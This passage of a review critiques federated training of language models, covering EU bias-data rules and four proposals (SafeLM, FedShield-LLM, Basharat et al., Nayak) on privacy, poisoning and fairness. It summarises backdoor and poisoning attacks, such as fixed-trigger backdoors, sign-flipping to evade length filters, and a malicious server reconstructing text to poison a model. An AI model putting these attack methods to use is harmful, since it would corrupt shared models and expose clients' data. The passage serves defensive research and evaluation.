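An organisation may use the exception only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict access to the data, protect it with up-to-date security and privacy measures, and record why it needed the data. It must not transmit the data to other parties or let them access it. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

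The ban on sharing matters most for federated training, because it appears to rule out hospitals sending patients' ethnic origins to a server run by another organisation. Each hospital could still count cases by group and contribute to a noisy total, provided the total is no longer personal data. Uploading encrypted records to another company's TEE is legally less certain, because the ban covers transmission as well as access.

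Sex and age are not special categories, so an audit of the income gap between men and women would not need this exception, though ordinary data-protection rules would still apply. An audit by race would need the exception, and a keyboard company that has never recorded its users' ethnicity would still have to ask them for it. For systems outside the high-risk class, Article 4a allows bias checks but does not require them. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include examining data for bias, apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

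## Systems built to meet several goals at once, and how they are tested

Organisations that train a language model together need all their protections to work at the same time, but most experiments test one defence with the others switched off. Google's keyboard runs several protections together in daily use, though Google's papers on it report no poisoning tests. A few researchers have proposed systems designed to meet several goals. Of the four described below, FedShield-LLM was tested mainly on language models, SafeLM partly on them, and the other two on small classifiers.

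### SafeLM

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *SafeLM*, set out to provide privacy, security, protection against misinformation and robustness to misleading inputs. Fairness is not on their list. They assume an honest-but-curious server and up to a fifth of clients being malicious. A round works like this:

1. Each client trains a rank-16 LoRA adapter for a model with 7 billion weights, partly on examples it has altered slightly to mislead the model.
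2. It reduces every number in its update to a sign. A number becomes +1 if it is at least as large as the median size of the numbers in the update, and −1 otherwise.
3. It encrypts each sign with the Paillier scheme, which allows anyone to add encrypted numbers without decrypting them.
4. The server adds up the clients' encrypted signs and decrypts the totals.
5. For each weight, the server takes the median of the clients' signs and moves the weight in that direction.

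After training, a separate module checks the model's claims against retrieved documents.

Steps 4 and 5 are incompatible as described, because the median requires each client's sign and the server has decrypted only the total. The server could use the sign of the total instead, which equals the median if every client encrypts +1 or −1, but Mohammad and Bayazıt do not mention this. If seven clients send +1 and three send −1, the total is +4 and the median is +1. But if one of the three encrypts −100 instead, the total is −95 and the weight moves the wrong way. To prevent this, clients would have to attach a zero-knowledge proof that each encrypted number is +1 or −1, which SafeLM does not include.

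A worse problem is that the server creates the key pair and keeps the decryption key, so it can decrypt any single client's update. Mohammad and Bayazıt say the guarantee holds even if the server is "fully compromised", but this cannot be right while the server has that key.

The communication figures also leave out the encryption. Keeping only the sign of each number shrinks an update from 450 to 14 megabytes. Paillier encryption with their key length then turns each one-bit sign into a 4,096-bit number, which would make the update about 58 gigabytes. They timed the encryption on only 35 numbers.

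#### What 15.1 decibels says about text

SafeLM's main privacy result is that an attacker's reconstructions fall from 31.7 to 15.1 decibels in peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure of image quality:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX²/MSE)

MAX is the largest value a pixel can have, and MSE is the mean squared error. The fall means the squared error is 46 times as large. On the usual pixel scale from 0 to 255, the typical error grows from about 7 to 45, which is enough to spoil a photograph.

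Text has no such scale, because a reconstructed embedding can be far from the original and still be closer to the right token than to any other, in which case the attacker recovers the exact word. TIGER recovers text by this kind of lookup. At a score of 15.1 decibels, an attacker could therefore have recovered most of the words or none of them, and telling which requires a measure such as ROUGE.

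In their privacy experiments, Mohammad and Bayazıt aimed the attack at network traffic rather than text. They used CIC-IDS2017, a set of 2.8 million traffic records labelled as benign or as one of six kinds of network attack. The "98.0% harmful-content detection accuracy" in the abstract is the accuracy of classifying these records. Their best detector was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that has no adapter and no gradient to invert.

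#### Poisoning, noise and ablations

When 20 percent of clients were malicious, a backdoor with a fixed trigger succeeded 91.3 percent of the time under plain averaging, 23.4 percent under Krum and 6.8 percent under SafeLM. The attackers did not adapt to the defence. The accuracy figures match those for network traffic, so this test probably did not use a language model either.

An ablation removes one component at a time to measure what each contributes. SafeLM's ablation table has no row for the system without its median filter and no column for backdoors. Other rows conflict with the rest of the paper. Removing encryption returns PSNR to 31.7, but according to the text, signs alone reduce it to 16.8. Without the document-checking module, the rate of invented claims is 33.5 percent in one table and 23.1 percent in another.

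The settings list ε = 1, with a clipping limit of 0.1 and noise of 0.01. If that noise is a standard deviation, the conversion formula Google uses gives an ε of about 98 for a single round.

SafeLM's results on language are more ordinary. Accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 31.2 to 46.1 percent, and the share of invented claims in news summaries fell from 34.7 to 20.5 percent. Document retrieval alone cut that share to 21.3 percent, and it would reduce invented claims in a centrally trained model too.

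### FedShield-LLM

*FedShield-LLM* has a simpler design. Each client trains a LoRA adapter, sets the smallest numbers in its update to zero (pruning), encrypts the rest and sends it to the server, which adds the encrypted updates. In the security proof, a trusted party other than the server decrypts the total, and the server holds only the public key. SafeLM lacks this arrangement. The encryption scheme, CKKS, packs many numbers into each encrypted block, so a client needs only about 15 seconds to encrypt some 30 million numbers.

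The experiments used Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights and three clients with similar data. FedShield-LLM had lower training loss than plain averaging or noisy adapters. The evidence on answer quality is thin, since it comes from seven questions, with each answer scored by how closely it resembled GPT-4o's. FedShield-LLM scored 0.69, noisy adapters 0.61 and plain averaging 0.58. In one printed example, the model answered that a shadow just after sunrise points south, when the correct answer, which GPT-4o gave, is west.

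Pruning is meant to add a second layer of privacy, so that even a server that can decrypt an update learns little from it. The researchers tested this by running DAGER on pruned, unencrypted updates.

| Share of numbers pruned | ROUGE-1 | Share of original tokens recovered | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8 | 49.3 | 50.1 |
| 50% | 58.8 | 52.2 | 53.8 |
| 60% | 40.6 | 29.1 | 34.7 |
| 70% | 45.3 | 34.4 | 39.7 |

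Pruning half of the numbers made recovery slightly better. The researchers attributed this to shorter, more formulaic reconstructions, which would raise precision without recovering more of the text, but the share of original tokens recovered also rose. Even at 70 percent pruning, the attacker still recovered a third of the tokens, so privacy depends on the encryption and on who holds the key. With only three clients, it also depends on the other two not colluding with the server, since they could subtract their own updates from the total.

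In FedShield-LLM's security theorem, "robustness" means resistance to attempts to infer data. The method has no defence against poisoning, and the researchers did not measure any form of fairness. They leave very uneven clients to later work, although they already describe the method as stable on "heterogeneous" data.

### Fairness, noise and filtering with a convergence proof

Of the four, only Basharat, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning*, include fairness. They describe their work as apparently the first to treat fairness, privacy and malicious clients together in both theory and experiment. They tested it on handwritten digits and a standard spam dataset, not on language models, with 20 clients, four of them malicious.

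Each client first computes a gradient that gives more weight to high losses. At the main setting, a client whose loss is three times another's computes a gradient three times as long, other things being equal. Each client then adds Gaussian noise to its gradient and sends it to the server. The server sorts the gradients by length, discards the shortest and the longest, and averages the rest.

The first and last of these steps conflict, because badly served clients send longer gradients to count for more, and the server discards the longest gradients. The conflict did no obvious damage in the experiment. Under an attack with large random updates, the fairness weighting cut the variance of accuracy across clients from 189 to 116, while average accuracy fell only from 92.6 to 92.0 percent. That variance is still a standard deviation of nearly 11 points, and the accuracy of the worst-served client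 is not reported. Variance alone can also be misleading, since Krum had the lowest variance (63) but an average accuracy of 75 percent.

An attacker can evade a filter based on length by reversing the sign of its gradient, which leaves the length unchanged. Basharat and colleagues tested this attack and report that their method performed best against it, perhaps because the 16 honest clients outnumbered the four attackers. They did not test attackers who choose the length of their updates to get past the filter.

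The paper gives the variance of the noise as 0.2, but it gives no ε to quantify the privacy claim and no limit on the length of a gradient. Without such a limit, the noise guarantees no privacy.

The convergence proof has a gap. One line contains an error term for malicious gradients that get through the filter. The term is missing from the next line, and the final bound depends only on training time and noise. Allouah and colleagues proved a lower limit on the error, which implies that some error must remain when clients differ and a fifth of them are malicious, however long training lasts.

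### Noise and a trimmed mean for banks and hospitals

Nayak (2024), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation*, combines two familiar methods. Clients clip their updates and add noise, and the server takes a trimmed mean. The tests use 12,000 artificial records with 24 features, divided unevenly among 20 clients, five of which attack by reversing and doubling their updates. The tests include no language model and no banking or healthcare data, although the title mentions both fields.

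The experiment is well designed because it tests each defence alone and then both together. F1 measures how well the model finds the rarer class, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 0.841 | 0.722 |
| Attack, no defence | 0.677 | 0.030 |
| Attack, noise only | 0.663 | 0.024 |
| Attack, trimmed mean only | 0.767 | 0.393 |
| Attack, both | 0.651 | 0.119 |

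With both defences on, the model is useless, although Nayak stresses that its F1 is about four times that of plain averaging. About 70 percent of the records belong to the common class, so always predicting that class would be right more often than the combined system is. Always predicting the rare class would give an F1 of 0.46.

It is not private either. Nayak's formula gives ε ≈ 9.3 on the assumption that each client takes part in one round out of 20 on average. In the algorithm, however, every client takes part in all 60 rounds, and Google's conversion formula gives an ε of about 940. Even with nine times as much noise, the most in the study, ε is still near 30. Nayak correctly concludes that noise erodes the benefit of the trimmed mean, but this happens long before the noise is strong enough to provide useful privacy.

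A trimmed mean may do even worse with a language model. In *Safe-FedLLM*'s tests on Llama-3.1-8B with 30 percent malicious clients, the trimmed mean scored 51.5 on the Rule measure of safety, compared with 51.7 for plain averaging. Whether such aggregation rules keep their guarantees at that scale is an open question, according to Luo and colleagues.

### The four proposals compared

In this table, "asserted" means that the paper makes the claim but its evidence does not support it.

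| | Mohammad and Bayazıt | *FedShield-LLM* | Basharat and colleagues | Nayak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Asserted for text, measured on network traffic | Proved for the encryption, if the server has no key | Asserted, no ε | Asserted, ε far too low |
| Resistance to poisoning | Measured | Not addressed | Measured, proof incomplete | Measured |
| Robustness to heterogeneity | Measured | Asserted | Measured | Measured on one split |
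| Client fairness | Not addressed | Not addressed | Measured as variance | Not addressed |
| Group fairness or social bias | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Attackers adapted to the defence | No | No | No | No |
| All defences on in one run | Reported, but impossible as described | In training, not in the DAGER test | Yes | Yes |
| Language model | In part | Yes | No | No |

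### A joint test

A better test would train one language model with one split of the data across clients and every defence turned on, then take all the measurements from that run. Otherwise, researchers can report how much training text an attacker recovers under strong noise, but report accuracy under weak noise.

| Report | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| ε and δ | From the noise and participation in this run, stating whether they protect an example or a whole client |
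| Text recovery | ROUGE, for an attacker who has exactly what the server receives, and for one who has what another client receives |
| Attack success rate | With attackers who know the defences, alongside accuracy on ordinary prompts |
| Average and worst-client accuracy | On examples that each honest client has held back |
| Bias score | Sentence pairs that differ only in the group they mention, and refusal rates for the same question about different groups |

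Listing what each party receives would expose some problems before training starts. SafeLM would fail this check because its server needs individual signs that it never decrypts.

Extending Nayak's comparison can show which defence causes which loss. Noise, hidden updates and a filter can each be on or off, giving eight combinations. Running each with and without attackers makes 16 runs, or 48 with three random seeds. The runs without attackers matter because Han, Jin and colleagues (2023) found in *FedSecurity* that nearly all existing defences lower accuracy even when nobody attacks.

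Systems should be tested on a model close in size to the one people will use. *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (2025), which evaluates only privacy, reports that larger models leak more. Noise is also harder to add to a large model. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) combined secure aggregation with noisy updates on Llama-3.1-8B, using the most noise that still allowed the model to train, and a malicious server could still reconstruct enough text to poison the model.

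*FedLLM-Bench* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2024) already provides a suitable set of clients. It builds four datasets from three public collections of instructions and conversations, dividing the text by the person or internet address it came from instead of inventing clients. One dataset, Fed-Aya, has 38 clients writing in eight languages, with an average of 671 examples per client. Making eight of these clients malicious would give about the share that SafeLM allows for.

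The smallest clients in this set have only about 100 examples. Holding back a fifth for testing leaves 20, which gives their scores an uncertainty of about 11 percentage points, so the worst-scoring language is worth reporting alongside the worst-scoring client. Strong privacy for whole clients is probably not feasible. If all 38 take part in 100 rounds, the noise added to every weight must be almost seven times the largest total contribution one client can make to reach ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Protecting single examples would be more realistic, provided the results are clearly labelled as example-level privacy.

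### How far existing benchmarks go

FedLLM-Bench has realistic clients and several of the right measurements, but it makes them on different datasets. On Fed-Aya, GPT-4 scored the answers in each language out of ten. The model trained with FedAvg averaged 4.90, with 8.00 for English and 2.00 for Telugu. Ye, Ge and colleagues measured safety on AdvBench with a second dataset, which has 747 clients, and tested differential privacy on a third, which has 100. They did not test poisoning or text recovery, and they included no bias score.

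Their privacy result also needs checking. They report that a model trained with ε = 0.001 for each whole client did about as well as one trained by a single client without noise. With ε that small, removing all 100 clients at once could change the probability of any result by only about 10 percent, plus one percentage point for δ. The model would have learned practically nothing from the clients, and the noise needed for that guarantee should ruin it. The actual noise was probably much weaker than the stated ε requires.

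FedSecurity adds attacks that FedLLM-Bench lacks. It can simulate backdoors, mislabelled data, arbitrary updates and data reconstruction, and its defences include Krum, the trimmed mean, clipping and weak noise. Han and colleagues demonstrate it on language models. Its reconstruction attacks predate DAGER, so a low success rate for them would be weak evidence that text is safe from reconstruction. The defences run on a server that can read every client's model, so they cannot be used with secure aggregation. The sample settings each name only one attack and one defence, and FedSecurity lists no fairness measures.

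The gap extends beyond these two. Oh and Bui (2026), in *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models*, compared six federated benchmarks with six for centrally trained models and found none that covers both federated training and trustworthy behaviour. They acknowledge that they rated the benchmarks by their own judgement. They attribute the gap to the structure of federated learning, because testing behaviour requires access to a model and privacy restricts that access. This is an obstacle when each client keeps a personal model. It is less of an obstacle for a shared model, because the server usually has the weights and can test the model for bias or refusals like any other. In a simulation, researchers have access to all the models and data, so privacy does not prevent a joint test.

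A recent base model may already have been trained on the public conversations in FedLLM-Bench. If so, an attacker who uses that model to guess likely sentences would recover more than they could from private text. To avoid this, testers would need a base model trained before the datasets were published, or unpublished conversations.
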